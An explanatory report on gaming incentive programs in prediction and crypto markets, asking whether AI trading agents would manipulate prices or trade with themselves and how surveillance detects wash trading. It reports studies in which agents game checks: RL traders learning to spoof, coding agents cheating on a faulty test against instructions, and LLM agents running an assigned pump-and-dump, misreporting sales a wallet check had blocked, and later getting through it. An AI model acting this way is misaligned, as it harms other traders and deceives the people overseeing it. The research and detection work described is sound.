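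A contract that names its source can still be ambiguous. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage during the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, and traders disagreed about whether this counted as performing. Kalshi judged the result too unclear for a Yes or No and paid holders according to the last price before trading stopped, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket's contract on the same question resolved to Yes. A trader who had bought Yes on one platform and No on the other as a safe arbitrage would have found that the two contracts could settle differently.

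### Tampering with the source

The clearest proven case of tampering with a physical measurement comes from crop insurance. A US federal program pays ranchers when an index of local rainfall falls below normal. In 2016 and 2017, Colorado ranchers covered or damaged rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas so the gauges would record too little rain. Two of them pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $6.6 million in total. Blocking a gauge requires little more than a metal pan, so *C* was close to zero apart from the risk of being caught.

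Prediction markets have given traders the same incentive to tamper with weather stations. In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police about suspected tampering with its temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, which Polymarket used to settle contracts on the day's high in Paris. The readings had jumped briefly on two evenings that month, and bets on the higher temperatures reportedly won about $34,000. A complaint is much weaker evidence than a guilty plea, but someone warming the sensor would produce this kind of short jump at a single station.

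A digital source can be changed too. In November 2025 a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, briefly showed a Russian advance in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, just before a Polymarket contract that relied on it was due to settle. The institute later said the edit was unauthorised.

Sometimes the event itself is easy to change. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on which words Coinbase executives would say on the company's October 2025 earnings call. At the end of the call, chief executive Brian Armstrong read out a list of those words, including "staking" and "Web3". Anyone who knew in advance that he would do this could have profited.

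Traders bet far more money on political decisions. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted $8 billion of trading in contracts that depended on decisions by one person or a small group in the military, the executive branch or a central bank. It also found that 25% of large long-shot bets on politics won, compared with 14% across all subjects. Some of those bettors may have had inside information, but prices in political markets may also be less accurate. Neither figure shows that an official changed a decision to win a bet.

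### Trades after the race has ended

In October 2026 Wired reported that more than $600 million of Polymarket's election trades came after the races had ended. The end of a race could mean when the polls close, when the count makes the winner obvious, when news organisations call the result, or when the contract resolves. Polymarket's 2024 presidential contract, for example, was to resolve once three news organisations agreed on the winner. Late trades can be bets on a known result, but those made while votes are still being counted can be real forecasts.

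Both sides may have reason to trade even after the winner is known. Someone holding winning contracts may sell at 99.5 cents to get cash immediately and avoid the risk of a strange ruling. The buyer accepts that risk for half a cent per contract. A buyer who spends $1 million earns about $5,000 if the contract resolves as expected, an attractive return for waiting a day or two. If all of the $600 million had gone to winning contracts at an average of 99 cents, the buyers' combined profit would have been only about $6 million.

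The finding means that Polymarket's election volume overstates how much money people put into forecasting. For scale, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) counted $133 million bet on November's congressional races across Kalshi, Polymarket and Polymarket US by 10 August. The two figures probably cover different elections, so one is not a share of the other. Late trades can also make the market look more accurate than it was if someone measures accuracy by the final price or weights prices by volume.

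The total alone can't show whether the late traders had inside information, influenced a ruling or traded with themselves. Prices and wallet records would help separate these explanations. Trades at 99 cents or more would suggest that people were mostly cashing out early. Purchases at 60 cents after a public call would suggest that fast traders were taking orders that others had forgotten to cancel. Wash trading would be more likely if the same group of wallets kept appearing on both sides of the trades, and it costs little in a contract whose price barely moves.

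### Which of these acts software can do alone

Trading on a contract's wording, influencing the ruling and altering the measured fact require different abilities, though people often describe all three as gaming the rules.

A language model can, without help, read the rules of thousands of contracts, compare them with the prices and buy where other traders seem to have read only the title. In 2025, traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit in June, and many news outlets called it a suit, but UMA's voters ruled No. For traders, how the voters would apply the wording mattered more than what he had worn. Trading on a good prediction of the ruling does not change the ruling or the facts.

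Software can also influence some rulings. Disputing a proposal or voting through UMA takes only a blockchain transaction, so an agent that controls a wallet with enough tokens could do either. It could also write forum posts to persuade other voters. On Kalshi, it could send arguments to the staff but could not vote.

Whether software can alter the fact depends on what the contract measures. If the fact is a market price, the agent needs only money and permission to trade, and in simulations trading agents have learned to move a benchmark in their own favour. To edit a map, the agent would need access to the account that controls it. To warm a weather sensor or cover a rain gauge, it would need a person or a robot, though it might hire someone online. Most customers' agents today are limited mainly by money. A Robinhood agent with the average account balance of about $1,700 could not noticeably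 move a bank index, but an order of a few hundred dollars can move the price of a thinly traded token or event contract.

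## Whether AI agents find and use such strategies

An agent that can read a program's rules and place orders is able to exploit many incentive programs, but will not necessarily do so. In simulated markets, algorithms trained only to make a profit have learned to manipulate prices. Language models have traded with themselves by accident, and some have played manipulative roles that researchers assigned to them. No published experiment appears to have offered an agent a rebate or reward formula to exploit, and there is apparently no documented case of an AI agent gaming a real incentive program.

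### Three routes to the same trade

Suppose an exchange pays a maker rebate larger than its taker fee, and an agent's account sells 100 contracts to itself. This could have happened in three ways:

- **Requested:** the owner told the agent to trade with itself for the rebates.
- **Discovered:** the owner asked only for profit, and the agent arrived at self-trading because it paid.
- **Accidental:** an old order to sell was still on the book when the agent sent an order to buy at a higher price.

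The exchange's record of the trade looks the same in all three cases, but the size of the rebate affects them differently. If the exchange cut the rebate below the fee, an agent that had discovered the trade would have no reason to continue, while accidental self-trades would go on at the same rate. A pre-trade check that rejects self-matches stops the accidents, but an agent seeking rebates could place its second order from another account.

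An agent trained by reinforcement learning may also find a strategy by accident, because it begins with partly random actions and repeats those that raise its score. A language model normally doesn't learn from its trades this way, because its developer has finished training it before a customer connects it to an account. It would have to work out the strategy from the incentive program's rules, its own recent results or accounts of earlier schemes in its training data.

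### How a profit reward can teach manipulation

Most experiments on whether agents discover such strategies involve spoofing, which means posting orders that one intends to cancel so that other traders see demand or supply that isn't there. Spoofing is illegal in the United States. It is also harder to learn than self-trading for a rebate, because the profit comes from a later trade and not from the fake order itself.

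Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, can connect the two. The program keeps an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the total profit that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it moves that estimate towards

*r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)*

where *r* is the profit it has just received, *s′* is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later profits.

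Suppose a program owns shares that it could sell immediately for a gain of 1 cent each. While trying actions at random, it posts a large order to buy just below the market price, at a cost of 0.1 cents per share it owns. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids, and the program sells its shares for a gain of 10 cents each. It first learns that selling at the higher price is worth 10 cents. The next time it posts such an order and the price rises, it values the order at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 = 8.9 cents, if *γ* is 0.9. Even if the price rises only half the time, posting the order is worth about 4.9 cents, compared with 1 cent for selling immediately. This calculation doesn't include what other traders believe, so the program can learn to deceive them without representing deception.

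### A trader that learned to spoof

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presented an early model of spoofing that included manipulative actions, and studied when a learning trader would use them. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) gave a Q-learning trader only ordinary actions. It could buy immediately, post an order to buy slightly below the market, refresh or cancel that order, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small cost for each message to the exchange.

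The simulated market had 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 traded on random valuations, and another 500 compared the price with their own estimate of the stock's value. The other ten predicted short-term price moves from the orders on the book, so a fake order could mislead them. Byrd also trained a detector on the order sequences of a hand-written spoofer. It scores a trader's last 20 order messages from 0 (no sign of spoofing) to 1.

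| Trader | Average daily profit | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learning trader that can only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning trader with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| The same, steered away from spoofing by the detector | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The learning trader with all six actions made over 100 times as much as the honest rules, and the detector classified most of its behaviour as spoofing. The table shows its profit with buy orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares, it made almost $121,000 a day.

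The spoofer's profit greatly understates the disruption. Byrd's averages imply that when the orders were for 2,500 shares, the ten traders who relied on the order book together lost about $7 million a day. The spoofer kept less than 1% of this, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 ordinary traders. A real spoofer's profits would probably not last as long, because real firms would soon stop using a signal that cost them so much, while the simulated ones kept trading on it.

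Byrd's result is good evidence that a profit reward can be enough for a trading program to learn to spoof, although Byrd made the strategy fairly easy to discover. The program chose from six actions, and Byrd had already confirmed that a fixed rule could spoof profitably using the same six.

The other traders' losses cast doubt on Byrd's conclusion that the steered trader stayed profitable without learning to spoof. With the steered trader in the market, the ten order-book traders still lost about $768,000 a day, about 55 times their losses alongside the learning trader that could not post orders. The steered trader may have misled them in a way the detector had not learned to recognise. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can discourage only behaviour the detector recognises.

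### Moving a price or a benchmark

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) gave their program more freedom. At each of 21 steps, it could buy or sell any amount up to a limit, as long as it ended with no position. It could therefore expect a profit only from its own effect on the price.

Such profits are possible if large orders move the price less, per unit, than small ones. Suppose an order for one unit moves the price by 1 cent, an order for four moves it by 2 cents, and each order trades at the midpoint of the move it causes. A trader who buys one unit four times raises the price by 4 cents and pays 8 cents more in total than four units would cost at the starting price. Selling all four at once then lowers the price by only 2 cents. The trader receives an average of 3 cents per unit above the starting price, or 12 cents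 in total, for a profit of 4 cents. If an order for four units moved the price by 4 cents instead, the trader would break even.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the program with a conventional method that was given the correct formula for price changes and estimated its parameters from the same amount of data. At intermediate volatility, the program found profitable manipulation even with little training data and beat the conventional method. The conventional method did better at low volatility. At high volatility both failed, because random price moves hid the effect of the trader's own orders. Prices in this model follow a formula, so no other traders can notice the pattern and trade against it.

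A settlement rule gives a learning trader a more direct reason to move a price. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a market whose trades determined a benchmark. One trader also had outside holdings that depended on the benchmark, and some of its strategies came from deep reinforcement learning. This trader did worse in the market itself but gained more on its outside holdings. In terms of the profit condition *N·s − C > 0*, it accepted a higher cost *C* to gain more from the shift *s*. SEBI alleges the same pattern in Jane Street's trades, which lost money on bank stocks and made more on options.

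The traders in the simulated market gained as a group only if the manipulator's outside profit is counted. Their gains from the trades alone fell, and anyone holding the opposite position in the benchmark would also have lost. The researchers supplied the motive by giving the trader a position to profit from, so the learning program had to find only the method.

### A bonus for trading more

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of trader on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. One kind sought steady returns, another followed trends, and the third received a bonus during training for every change in its position. They call the third kind a manipulator and describe it as a stylised stand-in for wash trading and front-running.

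The bonus has a break-even condition much like that of a maker rebate. Each trader could be uninvested, half invested or fully invested. If *κ* is the bonus per unit of position changed, *c* the transaction cost and *σ* the recent volatility of the price, trading back and forth raises the score, apart from any gain or loss on the price, when

*κ > c/σ*

The cost is divided by *σ* because the researchers scored returns relative to volatility. With a cost of 0.1% and hourly volatility of 1%, pointless trading raises the score if the bonus is above 0.1. If volatility halves, the bonus must be above 0.2. Trading costs therefore reduced the manipulator's score least when prices were volatile, which may help explain why recent volatility was among the inputs that most influenced its choices.

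The manipulator had the fewest periods of heavy losses, but those periods lasted the longest. This was a pilot with one training run per configuration, and Aldridge and colleagues compared the results by looking at charts. They therefore treat the results only as motivation for further tests.

The result is also weak evidence that an agent would game a venue's rewards, because the researchers effectively requested the extra trading when they wrote the bonus. The agents could not make wash trades, since they traded separately, could not affect prices and had no second account. An agent on a real venue would also have to find the bonus in the rules and weigh it against fees in dollars.

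A theoretical companion paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), includes a maker rebate, which helps market makers withstand more trend-following before they all leave at once. But the model's makers earn the spread as a venue would hope, and Aldridge does not test whether an agent would collect the rebate by trading with itself.

### Language models that traded with themselves

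The best evidence on accidental self-trading comes from *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator built to test controls on trading agents. The agents were two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute during each 12-minute session, the model received the order book, its own open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders.

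The models had one of two legitimate tasks, either buying 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) cheaply or making a market by offering to buy and sell while holding a net position of at most 30 lots. Some prompts added a one-sentence reminder about conduct. In some sessions, the simulator applied pre-trade checks, and in some, prices reacted to imbalances in the order book. Market conditions included a price jump, a trend reversal and a withdrawal of liquidity. Haiku completed all 1,440 sessions, and Sonnet completed a smaller set of 240.

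Surveillance rules looked for three patterns resembling spoofing and for self-matches. Neither model triggered an alert while buying. In the market-making sessions, every alert was a self-match:

| Market-making sessions | With a self-match | Average lots traded each way |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no checks | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, no checks, reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, all checks | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
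| Sonnet, all checks, reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, no checks | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, no checks, reminder | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, all checks | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, all checks, reminder | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

A self-match can easily happen when the price moves between two decisions. Suppose a model has a sell order on the book at 1,002 and the price rises. A minute later, the model tries to quote around the new price by sending a buy order at 1,003, without cancelling the sell order. If its own sell order is now the cheapest offer, the model buys from itself.

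These self-matches were almost certainly accidents, because the simulator did not reward them. Sonnet may have had more of them because it traded more than Haiku and often kept orders at several prices, which left more of its own orders for a new one to hit. A conventional market-making program would normally track its open orders and cancel any that a new order would hit before placing it. Sonnet could see a list of its open orders each minute but did not use it reliably.

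The reminder appeared to help Sonnet avoid trading with itself, with no detectable loss of trading overall. The difference between 10 and 2 sessions is less certain than it looks because the 30 sessions used only 15 different price paths. Haiku rarely traded with itself anyway, and the reminder had no detectable benefit for it but reduced its trading by 2.8 lots each way, or about a fifth.

### What the checks cost

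The checks eliminated self-matches by rejecting any order that would trade against the account's own orders. The simulator rejected 16 such orders from Sonnet, so there were zero alerts under these conditions because the check worked, not because the model had become more careful.

With the checks on, Sonnet traded 3.2 fewer lots each way per session, a drop of about 15%. Most of the rejections were unrelated to self-trading. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a rule against having orders at more than two prices on one side of the book, and nine exceeded a cap on total order size. A broker worried only about self-trading could probably avoid much of this drop in trading by using the self-trading check alone.

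The checks may also have reduced genuine trading by less than 15%. In a self-match, the same trader is both buyer and seller, so if the totals without checks included self-matches, part of the lost volume was traders trading with themselves.

### When someone asks for manipulation

Nandi and colleagues also told Sonnet exactly how the simulator and its surveillance rules worked, and asked it for a profitable order schedule that would not trigger an alert. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds. It replied that the task amounted to designing a spoofing schedule to evade surveillance, and offered to help with detection instead. Separate automated searches did find schedules that benefited from moving the simulated price without triggering those rules.

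The refusals are encouraging, but the researchers tested only one wording of the request, and it made the purpose obvious. An owner who wants rebates might ask an agent to "qualify for the top reward tier at the lowest cost". That request does not mention manipulation, and an agent could also fulfill it honestly.

A different setup produced far more cooperation. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) put ten copies of an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated crypto exchange and gave them roles. They told a wealthy trader called GoldenWhale to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and told the promoter, CryptoGuru, to buy early, create enthusiasm and sell before the others. The models chose their own words, orders and timing over 72 simulated hours.

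In one run, GoldenWhale created a token called MOON and kept 35 million MOON. CryptoGuru publicly predicted that the price would rise three to five times and privately planned when to sell. A small investor, HappyTrader, cited the promotion and bought about $4,000 of MOON. In the next round, GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru claimed to have sold some of their tokens, but an automated check on their wallets had blocked both sales. The check blocked four more attempts by GoldenWhale in rounds 49 to 52. In round 53 it only flagged GoldenWhale's request, and by the end of the round GoldenWhale had no MOON left.

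HappyTrader sold half its tokens one round after buying them and then had slightly more cash than before the purchase. Li and colleagues call this a pump-and-dump pattern but do not claim that it harmed an identifiable victim.

The experiment shows that Haiku 4.5 can carry out a manipulation plan in some detail when its instructions give it one. As Li and colleagues point out, it does not show that the model would come up with the plan on its own. It also can't explain why Haiku 4.5 cooperated when Sonnet 5.5 refused, because the models differ in age and size and the requests were framed differently. Li and colleagues presented the scheme as a set of roles in a virtual market, while Nandi and colleagues openly asked for a way around surveillance.

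The wallet check labelled 745 requests as possible wash trading and blocked 30 of them. These labels came from another language model and a set of simple rules, so they do not establish how many wash trades there were. Agents also had to make at least one financial request every round, which may have produced trades with no purpose.

Future agents may learn to promote the assets they trade. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) considers traders that learn by reinforcement and can publish text written by a language model. If an agent's posts raise the price before it sells, its profit reward could reinforce posting, just as the profit reward Byrd used reinforced fake orders.

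### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other traders copied Alan Chen's circular trades in PJM after seeing his transmission reservations. Trading agents could also copy each other if they share trading records or can see which agents have earned the largest rewards. The closest evidence comes from programming experiments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 of them, with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and failed correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

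In the first experiment, 7% of agents that worked alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated. When the shared record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Vaid told some agents, which worked alone and had no examples to copy, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read that sentence. An exchange's reward formula also specifies what the exchange will accept and pay for, so an agent might treat it as permission too. However, a formula that pays for volume also offers the agent money, which might make gaming more likely than in Vaid's experiment.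 Models have also probably seen many descriptions of wash trading as illegal, and fewer warnings about faulty programming tests, which might make gaming less likely.

Cheating did not occur with every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A warning from an honest agent also reduced cheating, in one comparison from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. These results all come from programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

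### No documented live case

Agents are already trading on real exchanges, and some venues pay people to use them. In June, the large crypto exchange Bybit (2026) announced a prize pool of 30,000 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, for customers who use its AI subaccounts. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes Alex Svanevik, chief executive of the blockchain data company Nansen, who expects agents to be the normal way to trade by 2028. Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) are more sceptical. They said the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep people in these jobs for a while.

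The dispute over Kalshi's ether trades is the closest recent case, but it involves market makers and fast traders who probably use conventional software. Nobody appears to have blamed AI agents, and Kalshi denies that wash trading took place.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that agents do not game rewards. Most retail brokers have let agents trade for less than a year, and mainly in stocks, where customers rarely receive rebates. Crypto exchanges offer more rewards, but their public records don't show whether a person or an agent chose a trade. An exchange that can tell the two apart may handle a case privately by cancelling the rewards or closing the account.

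### The missing experiment

The experiments so far differ in the route they tested and in what they rewarded or asked for:

| Experiment | Route | What the agent was supposed to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd | Discovered | Trading profit |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Discovered | Cash from buying and selling equal amounts |
| Shearer and Rauterberg | Discovered, with the motive supplied | Gains from trading and from a benchmark |
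| Aldridge and colleagues | Requested through the training reward | Returns plus a bonus for turnover |
| Nandi and colleagues, ordinary tasks | Accidental | Buying cheaply or making a market |
| Nandi and colleagues, spoofing request | Requested, but refused | Profit without alerts |
| Li and colleagues | Requested | An assigned role and a valuable portfolio |
| Vaid | Discovered or copied | Code that passes tests |

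None of them includes a trading venue that pays the agent by a published formula. A direct test could use a simulator like TradeGauntlet and give the agent a fee schedule to read. The agent's owner would ask only for profit, and honest market making would earn a modest amount. The test would have two versions, both with a taker fee of 1 cent per contract, that differ only in the maker rebate. With a rebate of 0.4 cents, an agent that sold 100 contracts to itself and bought them back would lose $1.20. With a rebate of 1.2 cents, it would earn 40 cents.

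If an agent traded with itself equally often in both versions, the self-trades would probably be accidents. If it did so more often when the rebate exceeded the fee, the payment would be the cause of the increase. With 100 sessions of each version, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of sessions with self-trades from 10% to 25%. A third version, in which the owner explicitly asked for self-trades, would measure how often the agent complied or refused.

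Researchers could also vary the experiment by blocking self-matches and giving the agent a second account, to see whether it moved the trades there. They could show it a list of top earners, some of whom were trading with themselves. They could also change where the reward appears in the prompt, since DXRG's agents mentioned trading fees far more often when the sentence about fees came first. Reporting the loophole to the owner or the exchange should count as a separate result, because an agent can notice a faulty formula without exploiting it.

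The experiment need not be expensive. The 1,680 language-model sessions in TradeGauntlet cost $18.60 at list prices, about a cent each. Longer sessions and models that reason before each order would cost more, but probably not enough to explain why nobody seems to have published such a test.

Researchers could run the same test on a program trained by reinforcement learning. If the program is allowed to trade with itself, it would probably learn to do so for a rebate faster than Byrd's trader learned to spoof, because the rebate arrives with the trade. Byrd's trader had to connect a fake order with a profit several steps later.

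## What surveillance can detect

Surveillance staff at a real exchange have to work from records of orders and accounts, because nobody can switch off a rebate to see whether an agent stops trading with itself. They can easily find a single account on both sides of a trade, but as the trading spreads across accounts and companies, the evidence gets weaker and more people hold parts of it.

| Pattern | What would reveal it | Who has the data |
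|---|---|---|
| One account trades with itself | The account number on both orders | The venue |
| Linked accounts at one venue | Identity checks, payments between accounts, repeated trades with each other | The venue; on a blockchain, the public can see trades and payments but not names |
| One person using several brokers | A customer number that is the same at every broker | US regulators, for stocks and listed options |
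| Unrelated people whose agents behave alike | The agents' instructions and logs | The owners, and sometimes the broker or the AI company |

### One account on both sides

Many exchanges use self-match prevention, which stops an account or firm from trading with itself. Every order carries an identifier for the account or firm that sent it. When a new order is about to trade with a waiting one, the exchange's software compares their identifiers and, if they are the same, cancels the new order, the waiting order or both. A check like this stopped the language models in TradeGauntlet from trading with themselves.

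Self-match prevention doesn't stop a person from trading with themselves through two accounts unless the exchange knows that the same person controls both. It can also block honest trades, for example between two departments of a bank that decide separately but share an identifier.

Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, according to *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study from Columbia University and Barnard College. The study dates almost all of Polymarket's wash trading to after June 2024, more than a year after the block began. But anyone could open another wallet without showing identification, and trading was free.

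### Linked accounts at one venue

An exchange that checks its customers' identities can look for accounts that share a name, a bank account or a device, but this won't expose two friends who cooperate. On a blockchain, the public can see every trade and every payment between wallets, but not the owners' names.

The simplest approach is to look for pairs of wallets that undo each other's trades. In November 2024, two Polymarket wallets called MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) searches for self-matches and for trades that the same pair reverses within about four minutes. Across 600 Polymarket markets, the median share of such trades was 0.97%, and the highest was 22.2%. The study calls its figures a lower bound, because wallets can also pass contracts along a chain. Sirolly and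 colleagues describe a case in which 16 wallets passed the same 95 contracts among themselves in 985 trades.

Surveillance can also measure how concentrated a wallet's trading is among a few counterparties. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) squares the share of a wallet's volume that went to each counterparty and adds the squares. A wallet that trades equally with two others gets 0.5, and one with a single counterparty gets 1. The study excludes purchases by wallets at 0.5 or above. These wallets were 17.7% of the total but accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent. Many were probably harmless, since a beginner who buys once from one market maker also gets a 1.

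### The Columbia method on five wallets

Sirolly and colleagues start from the observation that wash traders usually close their positions quickly, so that they can use the same money again. Market makers do this too, but they trade with all kinds of customers, while wash traders deal mostly with each other. The method has four steps:

1. Give each wallet a starting score, which is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed its position, meaning that it brought its holdings back almost to zero.
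2. Replace each score with the average of two numbers: the wallet's starting score and the mean score of its counterparties, weighted by how much it traded with each.
3. Repeat the second step until the scores stop changing. On Polymarket's data this took 12 rounds.
4. In each market, pick the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separates high-scoring wallets from the rest, so that as little trading as possible crosses the line. Flag a trade only if both wallets are above the threshold. If no threshold separates them well, flag nothing.

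In symbols, if *x⁰* is a wallet's starting score and *b* is the share of its volume that it trades with counterparty *j*, the second step is

*x ← ½ (x⁰ + Σ b·xⱼ)*

Suppose wallets A and B belong to the same person. A buys 25 contracts from M, a market maker. A and B then pass them back and forth 38 times, and A sells them back to M. Meanwhile, M sells 475 No contracts to customer C and 475 Yes contracts to customer D, who both hold them until the market resolves. M's sales to C and D cancel out, so M ends with no open position, as do A and B.

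| | A | B | M | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts traded | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 475 each |
| Starting score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After one round | 1 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| After two rounds | 0.988 | 1 | 0.763 | 0.263 |
| Final score | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.688 | 0.344 |

At the start, the method doesn't distinguish M from the wash traders. In the first round, M's counterparties have a mean score of 0.05 because 95% of M's trading is with C and D, so M's score falls to the average of 1 and 0.05, or 0.525. It later recovers slightly because trading with M raises the customers' scores. A and B keep each other's scores close to 1.

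Only A and B end up above 0.8, so the method flags the 950 contracts they traded with each other, or 49% of the market's volume. It doesn't flag A's two trades with M. Those trades could also make a search for closed loops fail here, because the contracts came from an outsider and went back to one.

### What it found on Polymarket

Sirolly and colleagues ran the method on every order-book trade on Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025, a total of 29 billion contracts. It flagged 24% of the volume and 14% of the 1.26 million wallets. The share varied greatly over time:

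| Period | Flagged share of weekly volume |
|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | close to zero |
| December 2024 (peak) | nearly 60% |
| June to late September 2025 | below 5% |
| Early October 2025 | about 20% |

The method flagged 45% of all volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in other political markets and 3% in crypto markets. In single weeks, the flagged share reached 90% in sports and 95% in elections. But fewer than one market in ten had any flagged trades.

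These are shares of contracts, not of money, so the headline figure doesn't mean that wash trading made up a quarter of the money traded on Polymarket. A contract that costs a tenth of a cent counts as much as one that costs 90 cents, so wash traders seeking a high count choose cheap contracts. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election had the fifth-highest volume in Polymarket's history, at 326.5 million contracts. Those contracts cost $2.6 million in total, and the method flagged 98.5% of them. One group of 43,000 wallets traded 188 million contracts for about $1 million.

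The likely motive was the token airdrop that many users were hoping for. Sirolly said that peaks in wash trading were more likely to follow rumours about a token than news about the events themselves (Beyoud, 2025, *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*). The researchers do not suggest that Polymarket was responsible. When the study came out, the company said it was reviewing the findings and had no immediate comment.

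*Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of how well Polymarket prices predict the timing of events, reused the method with the same settings and flagged 13.8% of contracts. This doesn't contradict the original figure, because the later study computed the scores only from the markets it examined.

### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody has a list of which Polymarket trades were wash trades, so Sirolly and colleagues could not measure the method's error rate directly. They checked the method in several other ways.

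The best evidence for the method comes from payments between wallets, which the method does not use. The researchers traced the money behind a network of 1,028 wallets to a single wallet called fengchu, which had sent about 5,000 digital dollars to each of six others. The network traded contracts worth $407 million, almost all of it between its own wallets, and lost only $511 overall. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within the network.

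The new method also picked out wallets with suspicious habits, though it used no information about those habits. Among wallets that had closed a position, 44% of those scoring at least 0.9 typically closed positions within a minute of opening them, compared with 6% of those scoring below 0.8. An older method looks for groups of trades that leave everyone's position unchanged. It found only 26.5% of the volume that the new method flagged, while the new method found 80.5% of the volume that the older one flagged.

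These checks are better evidence of how many wash trades the method catches than of how many honest trades it flags by mistake. The researchers found their test groups by starting with wallets that already looked suspicious and adding wallets that often traded with them. A network method is likely to handle groups found this way best.

Even so, it flagged only 8.7% of the internal trading of one group of 890 wallets and none in another group of 1,816. It also flagged nothing in the two largest markets, on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election, because no threshold separated the suspects well enough. The research firm Chaos Labs had concluded that about a third of the volume in the presidential market was probably wash trading. One of the two estimates must be badly wrong, but the public data does not show which.

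The method could also make the opposite error and flag lawful market makers. Suppose several unrelated trading programs always close their positions, and do half their trading with each other and half with customers who hold their contracts to the end. Their scores would settle at 0.8, the bottom of the range for suspects. The fourth step would still clear them, because half their trading is with outsiders. But if nearly everyone in a market used agents that open and close positions all day, the agents would have few outsiders to trade with. The method might then flag the whole market, even if every agent had a different owner and a genuine reason to trade.

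Sirolly and colleagues also expect wash traders to change their behaviour if exchanges adopt the method. The starting score is easy to replace, and the researchers suggest alternatives such as how long a wallet ties up its money or whether it was opened at about the same time as its counterparties' wallets.

One of their groups shows a gap in Kalshi's argument that wash trades produce no profit or loss. Its 514 wallets gained or lost an average of $17,134 each, but their combined profit was only $1,347. But the network method can't settle the dispute over Kalshi's ether trades, because Kalshi's public data is anonymous.

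### Testing trade sizes

Most large crypto exchanges also publish trades without account numbers. Before the Columbia study, *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) presented tests that need only the size of each trade, and applied them to trades on 29 exchanges from July to November 2019.

One test for fake trades uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many natural collections of numbers. The expected frequency of a first digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of trade sizes should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Another test checks for round numbers, because people like to buy 100 or 500 units, while software that generates fake trades often doesn't favor round sizes. A third checks whether the frequency of very large trades falls with size at the usual rate for financial markets.

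The exchanges licensed by New York State passed the tests. Among the unlicensed exchanges, the better-known ones failed more than 20% of the tests and the obscure ones failed more than 60%.

Cong and colleagues used round numbers to estimate how much of the volume was fake. Suppose licensed exchanges have three units of unrounded volume for every unit of round volume. By that benchmark, an unlicensed exchange that reports 100 units of round volume should have 300 unrounded. If it reports 1,900 unrounded, the extra 1,600, or 80% of its total volume, count as wash trading. In the real data, the estimate for unlicensed exchanges averaged 77.5%.

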